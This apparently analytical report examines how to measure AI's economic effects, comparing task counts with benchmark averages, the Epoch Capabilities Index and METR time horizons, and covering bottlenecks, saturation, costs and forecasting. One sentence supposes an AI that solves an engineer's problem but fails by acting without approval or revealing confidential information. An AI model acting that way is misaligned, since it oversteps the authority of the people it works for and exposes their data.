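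Charles Jones applied the weak-link idea to whole economies, where cheap and abundant output in some industries can't make up for a shortage in others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, put it into a formula for production in stages. Suppose AI makes the output of one stage unlimited while people put the same effort as before into the next. If the elasticity σ is below one, the next stage's output rises to at most

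(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

times what it was. Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%. If θ is 0.9 and σ is 0.25, unlimited output from the earlier stage raises the later one by a factor of only 2.2. The simpler formula gives a factor of 10 when AI does 90% of the work, because it lets workers spend the time they save on the remaining tasks. How much people can shift their effort may therefore matter as much as how many tasks AI can do.

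### More code, but fewer additional releases

Software development provides some of the best evidence on these limits, because developers leave records of each stage of their work. Demirer and colleagues combined Microsoft's data on AI use with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

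The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Commits, which are saved sets of changes to the code, rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers added the agents that work alongside them, and 180% with all three. The effect was much smaller at later stages:

| Stage | Output with all three generations of tools |
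|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. Developers can generate far more code, but someone still has to review it, fit it into the project and decide what to release. The simple formula would give a 30% rise in releases if AI had removed 23% of the work behind each release and developers had spent all the time saved on more releases.

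The study wasn't a randomised experiment. Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it is. The researchers found no similar effect when they applied their method to coding tools without AI, so this timing probably doesn't explain the main result. Counting releases could also understate the benefit, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single bug fix. The study has only indirect evidence of quality.

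The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. Perhaps the additional apps are poor, or people need more time to find them. Either way, output per worker can reach the limit only if somebody wants the additional output. An office able to handle eight times as much bookkeeping will produce that much only if it has the work to do.

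### Moving workers and reorganising the work

The opposing view is that bottlenecks are temporary because people and firms respond to them. A developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. The formula with θ rules this out by holding human effort at each later stage fixed, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would adjust. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply a similar argument to the O-ring model. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better, which may make that worker more valuable.

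Li and colleagues cite evidence of this from Hampole and co-authors, who found that greater exposure to AI reduced firms' demand for labour on average, but that exposure concentrated in a few tasks could increase it, as workers moved to other tasks. Davidson suggests that machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. Here too, people moved to other jobs over the next three centuries, many of which hadn't existed in 1700.

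Firms can also use AI at the bottleneck. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a productivity gain shrinks at every stage it passes through, so a small improvement near the end can raise final output more than a large one at the start. The newest coding agents already produce whole pull requests. If later agents could review pull requests reliably, firms could make more releases without writing code any faster.

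Both sides can be right about different periods. Davidson's shorter post on the same research, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, points out that AI can't easily take over 20% of a job when the tasks are entangled and the firm has organised the work around one person who knows the full context. Firms normally deal with this by reorganising the work, which typically takes decades. Bottlenecks are therefore likely to matter most when AI improves faster than firms can reorganise.

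### Difficulty that comes from the organisation

A human resources employee who has to set service dates after a merger spends most of the work getting facts from other people, which shows why reorganising is slow. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres and colleagues call this organisational difficulty. They distinguish it from technical difficulty, which is how hard the task is once somebody has supplied the goal, the information and the authority to act.

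A task can be technically difficult but organisationally simple, such as solving a hard engineering problem from a complete specification, or the reverse. A production engineer with a simpler problem may need information from the design department, the finance department's approval to buy parts, and a manager's decision to go ahead. An AI that solved the engineer's problem in a minute would save little time if the approval took two weeks. It could also find the right answer and still fail, by acting without approval or revealing confidential information.

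The paper's survey of benchmarks showed that most tests of AI leave out this kind of difficulty. About half of the benchmarks that include any of the six organisational conditions include only one, and benchmarks that report how well models cope with a condition are even rarer. Barres and colleagues suggest this omission as one of several possible reasons why AI's economic effects have been smaller than its benchmark results would predict.

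Their survey shows what benchmarks omit, but it doesn't show that AI is bad at the omitted work. An AI agent might be better than a person at getting documents from twenty colleagues. To find out, testers could give an agent the service-date task twice, once with all the documents and once with only a list of the people who have them. If it succeeded only with the documents, a task count based on that version would overstate the agent's value to the employer.

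## How task counts compare with benchmark scores

Counting tasks is slow, while developers publish dozens of benchmark scores on the day they release a model. If one of these scores, or a combination of them, showed how many tasks a model could do, nobody would need to count. The main candidates are the average benchmark score, the capability index and the time horizon.

### How the other measures work

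To calculate an average benchmark score, a tester runs a model on several benchmarks, puts the scores on a common scale and takes the mean, sometimes with weights. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes a well-known average covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. It gives GPT-6 Astra 57 points at maximum reasoning effort and 43 at low effort, so anyone reporting an average has to state the setting used.

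Averaging benchmark scores gives every point equal weight. Suppose one model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, and another scores 75% and 25%. Both average 50%, even if gaining 15 points on the hard benchmark takes far more progress than gaining 15 on the easy one. Averages also aren't comparable between models tested on different benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to solve both problems. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores on each benchmark:

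expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on it, and a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and steepness together from the scores, so two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. It requires at least four benchmark results per model. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI fixed it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

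For the time horizon, METR measures difficulty in advance, by timing people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, skilled programmers and other specialists attempted most of the 170 tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. The tasks took people between 1 second and 30 hours. A 3-second example is picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, and an 8-hour one is speeding up a program for testing stock trades. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve for each agent:

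probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln d)))

Here d is the time a human takes to do the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of d at which an agent succeeds half the time. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds and o3's was 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

The horizon measures task length by how long people new to the project would take, not by how long an AI works on its own. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take an experienced employee between 7 and 24 minutes.

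### The trouble with measuring the newest models

METR can find the length at which a model starts to fail only if it has enough tasks that the model can't do. By early 2026, it had begun to run out of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours. METR (2026) had already expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

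The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about how long people take. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change the trend. The trend is therefore better established than any one model's horizon.

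METR updated the measure in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Progress has been much faster on work that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

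### From ability to a task count

ECI and the time horizon both assume that a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the difficulty of the task. If that is right, the same assumption also determines the task count. Suppose a model of ability x does a task of difficulty b with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(x − b)))

where a is how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. The task counts if p is at least the required reliability t. Rearranging p ≥ t gives:

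1. exp(−a(x − b)) ≤ (1 − t)/t
2. a(x − b) ≥ ln(t/(1 − t))
3. b ≤ x − ln(t/(1 − t))/a

The task count is the number of tasks on the list that are no harder than this cut-off. At t = 50% the logarithm is zero, so the cut-off equals the model's ability. A stricter pass mark lowers the cut-off. If a = 2, the cut-off is 1.1 below the model's ability at t = 90% and 2.3 below it at t = 99%.

To turn the cut-off into a share, we also need to know how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty. The table assumes that difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a = 2.

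| Ability | Average success rate | Share passed at 50% | Share passed at 90% | Share passed at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 22% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 14% | 1% |
| 1 | 78% | 84% | 46% | 10% |
| 2 | 93% | 98% | 82% | 38% |
| 3 | 99% | 99.9% | 97% | 76% |

Ability rises by the same amount in each row, but the share of tasks passed does not. Between abilities of 1 and 2, the share passed at 90% rises from 46% to 82%, while the share passed at 50% rises only from 84% to 98%. Progress across the same models would therefore seem to be levelling off to someone using the 50% mark and speeding up to someone using the 99% mark.

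The count rises fastest when the cut-off passes through the difficulties where most of the tasks are. It can also stop rising while ability improves. If half the tasks on a list have a difficulty of −2 and the other half 3, the share passed at 90% stays at 50% as ability rises from −0.9 to 4.1, then jumps to 100%. A plateau can therefore mean that AI has stopped improving or that the list has no tasks in some range of difficulty.

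If this model were exactly right, a task count would never rank a less able AI model above a more able one, whatever the task list or pass mark. In the imaginary office at the start of this report, Model A was better at booking travel and Model B at entering invoices, and their order depended on the pass mark. That couldn't happen if a single number described each model's ability. When real models change places from one list to another by more than chance would explain, the single number leaves out some of what matters.

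### Turning a time horizon into a count

METR's curve is a special case in which ability is ln h and difficulty is ln d. A task counts if the time it takes a person is no more than

h / (t/(1 − t))^(1/β)

METR's 2025 paper found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and the curve gives a 90% horizon about 13 times shorter than the 50% horizon and a 99% horizon about 200 times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8 hours, a 90% horizon of about 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. The last figure is especially uncertain, because METR doesn't have enough short tasks to measure reliability that high.

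An office that knew how long its tasks took could then count the ones under three hours, but this only works if length is the main thing that makes a task hard for AI. METR's own data show that other things matter too. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. For tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the curve with the same β would give GPT-5 a 44% to 59% chance of success on each, so none would count at a 90% pass mark. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so about a third would probably count.

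### Length and success on freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken professionals and found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models still can't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playing a video game to test it, but they can do some jobs in minutes that take a person hours, such as digital art or coding. The Center therefore doesn't report time horizons for the index.

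Even the best model had succeeded on only 38 projects at that point, so the data might not show a slight decline. A decline as steep as the one in METR's tasks would probably be visible. With β at 0.86, making a task ten times longer would cut a success rate of 30% to about 6%.

Differences between kinds of work could explain the result. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models see poorly. If the short projects in the index are mostly visual and many of the long ones involve code, models could do worse on longer projects within each kind of work and still show no decline overall. The Center could check this by comparing short and long projects within a single category, but it would need more successes than it has.

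Price doesn't work as a substitute for task length either. According to METR's note, a job's price on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of freelance software jobs, was unrelated to a model's chance of success. The METR researcher had expected price to track engineers' hours reasonably well and couldn't explain the result.

### Whether work benchmarks measure something separate

ECI can reduce many benchmarks to one number because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two possible reasons. A general ability may underlie all the scores, as seems to be the case in people, or AI companies may work on every domain before each release, for example by buying training data for each one. The difference matters for task counts because a general ability should carry over to clerical or legal tasks that nobody has trained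 a model on, while separate work on each domain would help only with the domains that companies chose.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether benchmarks based on paid work measure anything that other benchmarks don't. It used results on twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026. Four of the benchmarks were "economic": GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two tests of agents that use tools. Only 96 configurations, each a model at one effort setting, had results on all twelve.

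The first test used factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Under the rule Zhu had set in advance, the economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own.

The second test hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but statistically significant. It also appeared for most of the benchmarks unrelated to paid work, which suggests that a single number loses a little information about economic and non-economic benchmarks alike. The average did better than the three factors when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees,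 although those methods fitted the data less well.

Release date also explained about half of the variation in the dominant factor. This fits both of Epoch AI's explanations, since newer models could have more general ability or just more training in every domain. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the data were too limited to rule out no change.

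Strong correlations like these make an index a good way to choose between two models, but they don't show how many tasks either model can do. If three imaginary models score 50%, 70% and 90% on an exam and automate 1%, 2% and 3% of a list of tasks, the correlation is perfect, but the best model still automates only 3% of the tasks, not 90%. Zhu standardised every benchmark before the analysis, which removes this information about absolute levels.

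### GPT-5's 57% and 1.7%

GPT-5's results show how much a model's benchmark score and task count can differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It gives up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. In the same month, GPT-5 passed four of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, or 1.7%.

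These results are compatible. GPT-5 received all 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 for visual processing and none for storing new long-term memories. Good mathematics can make up for poor vision in a total score, but not in a project such as an animated advertisement, and most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index are visual or audio work. Errors in separate steps also add up over a long project, so a system with a moderate average score can complete very few projects.

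Hendrycks and colleagues say their score isn't a direct predictor of automation. The score is more useful for explaining a low task count than for predicting one. Raising GPT-5's visual score from 4 to 10 would have added only six points to its total but might have let it pass many more design projects, while six more points for memory might have made no difference to projects that come with a complete brief.

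### Whether a model can be "twice as capable"

How much better a new model is depends on what we measure. Calling it "twice as capable" only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. For example, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the point where water freezes.

Percentage differences between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also have no fixed meaning. GPT-5 scores 150, 15% more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every model and benchmark score, the index would fit the data equally well, but GPT-5's 50 would be 67% more than Claude's 30. Epoch AI acknowledges that absolute ECI values have no meaning by themselves.

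Equal steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are meant to represent equal progress, so going from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Any statement about the speed of progress based on the index depends on this assumption. Epoch AI used the index to conclude that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, also rests partly on ECI.

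The objection is that the equal steps come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. Its formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% on any benchmark as the same amount of progress as a rise from 50% to 73%. A different curve might fit the scores about as well but give steps of different sizes. New benchmarks could also distort the trend. Many of those published since 2024 test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which newer models do best, so the index may now favour those models.

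Epoch AI points out that growth in the time horizon also sped up in 2024, by 40%. This is some support, but METR's tasks might produce a similar distortion, because the short ones are single actions and the long ones require many steps in a row. These possible distortions make a figure like 90% much less certain than it looks, though they cast little doubt on the order of the models.

The time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, but a doubled horizon is hard to interpret as doubled capability. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. If capability were proportional to the horizon, those two months would have added as much capability as the entire history of AI before them. Counting doublings instead of hours avoids this implication, because the step from six hours to 12 is then the same size as the step from two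 seconds to four.

Doublings of an AI system's time horizon aren't equal steps in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

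A task count also has a true zero, so ratios between counts are meaningful. A model that can do 40 of the tasks on a given list can do twice as many as one that can do 20, but this doesn't make it twice as capable. In the table above, raising ability from 1 to 2 multiplies the share by 1.2 at a 50% pass mark, by 1.8 at 90% and by almost 4 at 99%. A model with a count of zero can still have some capability. The best models in Epoch AI's trials automated none of its tasks but met 65% of the requirements.

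The true zero therefore helps less than it might seem to. The count's real advantage is that its unit is work people need done, such as entering an office's invoices, whereas points on an index aren't useful in themselves.

### Doing many tasks and learning new ones

The AI researcher François Chollet raised a more basic objection to such measures in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at tasks, however many, isn't intelligence, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks that neither it nor its developer has prepared for.

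Two AI systems can have the same task count even if one learns new tasks more easily. Suppose each can do 60 of an office's 100 tasks, but the first learned each task from thousands of examples that its developer collected, while the second learned them from the staff handbook and a few corrections. If the office changes its accounting software, the second will probably adapt within days, while the first may have to wait for its developer to collect new examples. Nilsson would have preferred the second, because he meant the employment test for "educable" systems.

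Current models seem weak at learning from experience. Epoch AI had AI play a long strategy board game repeatedly to see whether it would improve. As of August 2026, the AI played fairly well from the start but had learned little or nothing from repetition. If later models learn on the job, a task count made before their release will understate what they can do after a month of work.

A related approach tests the abilities that tasks require. José Hernández-Orallo argued for it in *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). He later worked with Lexin Zhou and others on *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which rates how much each test question demands on 18 scales, such as reasoning and various kinds of knowledge, and finds the level of demand at which a model begins to fail. The resulting profile can predict how the model will do on questions it hasn't seen.

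For example, reconciling a bank account might require level 3 in reasoning and level 1 in vision, while animating an advertisement might require level 3 in both. A model with level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in vision should then be able to reconcile the account but not animate the advertisement. If such predictions were accurate for paid work, researchers could estimate a count for all of O*NET without testing every task. But someone would first have to use a one-sentence description of each task to rate the levels it requires, and exposure ratings have the same weakness.

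The argument for counting tasks is that buyers pay for completed work. An employer who needs invoices entered doesn't care whether the AI learned to do it from ten examples or ten million. This seems right for choosing a system to use this year. Chollet's objection matters more for predicting how a system will cope when the work changes. A tester can partly test this by adding tasks that people wrote after the model finished training, preferably of kinds that aren't on any public list.

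### Saturation and training to the test

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score near the maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, is a typical example. Lee reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can't score much higher by answering correctly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

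Harder replacements are more expensive to make. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that short text questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer no longer work as benchmarks, and that designers now have to give up at least one of those features. ECI adds new benchmarks as old ones saturate. The time horizon has no maximum score, but its confidence interval becomes very wide.

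Task counts based on a sample saturate, as benchmarks do. A model that passed all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index might still fail at other freelance work. A perfect score on most benchmarks shows only that a new benchmark is needed, but the closer a task list comes to covering all paid work, the stronger the evidence a score of 100% would be that a model can do all of it.

Developers can also train their models to do well on a particular test. Epoch AI warns that this may inflate some models' scores on its index, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for this reason. When METR (2026) left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. METR traced the drop to high scores on a few research tasks and thought those scores were legitimate, so the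 drop may reflect the small number of long tasks rather than cheating.

Training a model to do well on the test is partly a good thing when the test is a task count. If a developer trains a model on thousands of invoices because invoices are on the list, the model gets better at work that people pay for, whereas training on exam questions may produce a model that is good only at exams. The count is wrong only if the model has learned the answers to the particular invoices in the test, and testers can prevent this by using new invoices each time.

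### What each measure costs

ECI is the cheapest measure, because Epoch AI can calculate it mostly from scores that it or others already have. To calculate a time horizon, METR needs to know how long people take to do the tasks. Its 2025 paper used 2,529 hours of human attempts, which would cost about $126,000 at $50 an hour, the minimum rate that Lee reports. One attempt at a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. Once METR has the human times, testing a new model usually takes at least one to two weeks.

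With the Remote Labor Index, more of the cost recurs with each new model. Running Fable 5 on all 240 projects could cost up to $36,000, at up to $150 per project. Three evaluators then spend 11 minutes each on every project, or 132 hours in total. These recurring costs are why a reliable automated judge would be so valuable, and why most developers report cheaper measures more often.

### Which measure is best for forecasting

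Forecasters have relied most on the time horizon, because its trend has been fairly steady and its unit is easy to picture. Recently, the horizon has grown faster than they forecast. In April 2026, Lee expected models to complete week-long tasks some time in 2027 if the horizon kept doubling every six or seven months. By Faisal's account, they had done so by November 2026. In its 2025 paper, METR projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Growing from 40 hours to 167 takes just over two doublings, so at 3.6 months each, the horizon would reach one working month around mid-2027.

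Even if AI reached a month-long time horizon on software tasks, an employer couldn't tell from that what share of other work it could do. Task counts can be used to forecast that share directly, but their trend is harder to extend because the share can't go above 100%. One solution is to convert the share into a measure of ability, project that forward, and convert the result back into a share.

On the Remote Labor Index, for example, the best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November. If the difficulty of the projects follows a normal distribution, these rates put the cut-off for what AI can automate at 1.96, 1.00 and 0.22 standard deviations below the average difficulty. By this measure, the first rise of 13 points was slightly more progress (0.96 standard deviations) than the second rise of more than 25 points (0.78). Progress still sped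 up, because the second rise took four months instead of nine. Another step of 0.78 would raise the rate to about 71%, whereas doubling the rate would give 83%.

This forecast depends on the assumed distribution, just as ECI depends on its S-shaped curve. It also doesn't distinguish better scaffolds and bigger budgets from better models. If many of the remaining projects are much harder than a normal distribution implies, the rate could stall well below 71%. The Center for AI Safety could check this by publishing how close each failed project came to passing.
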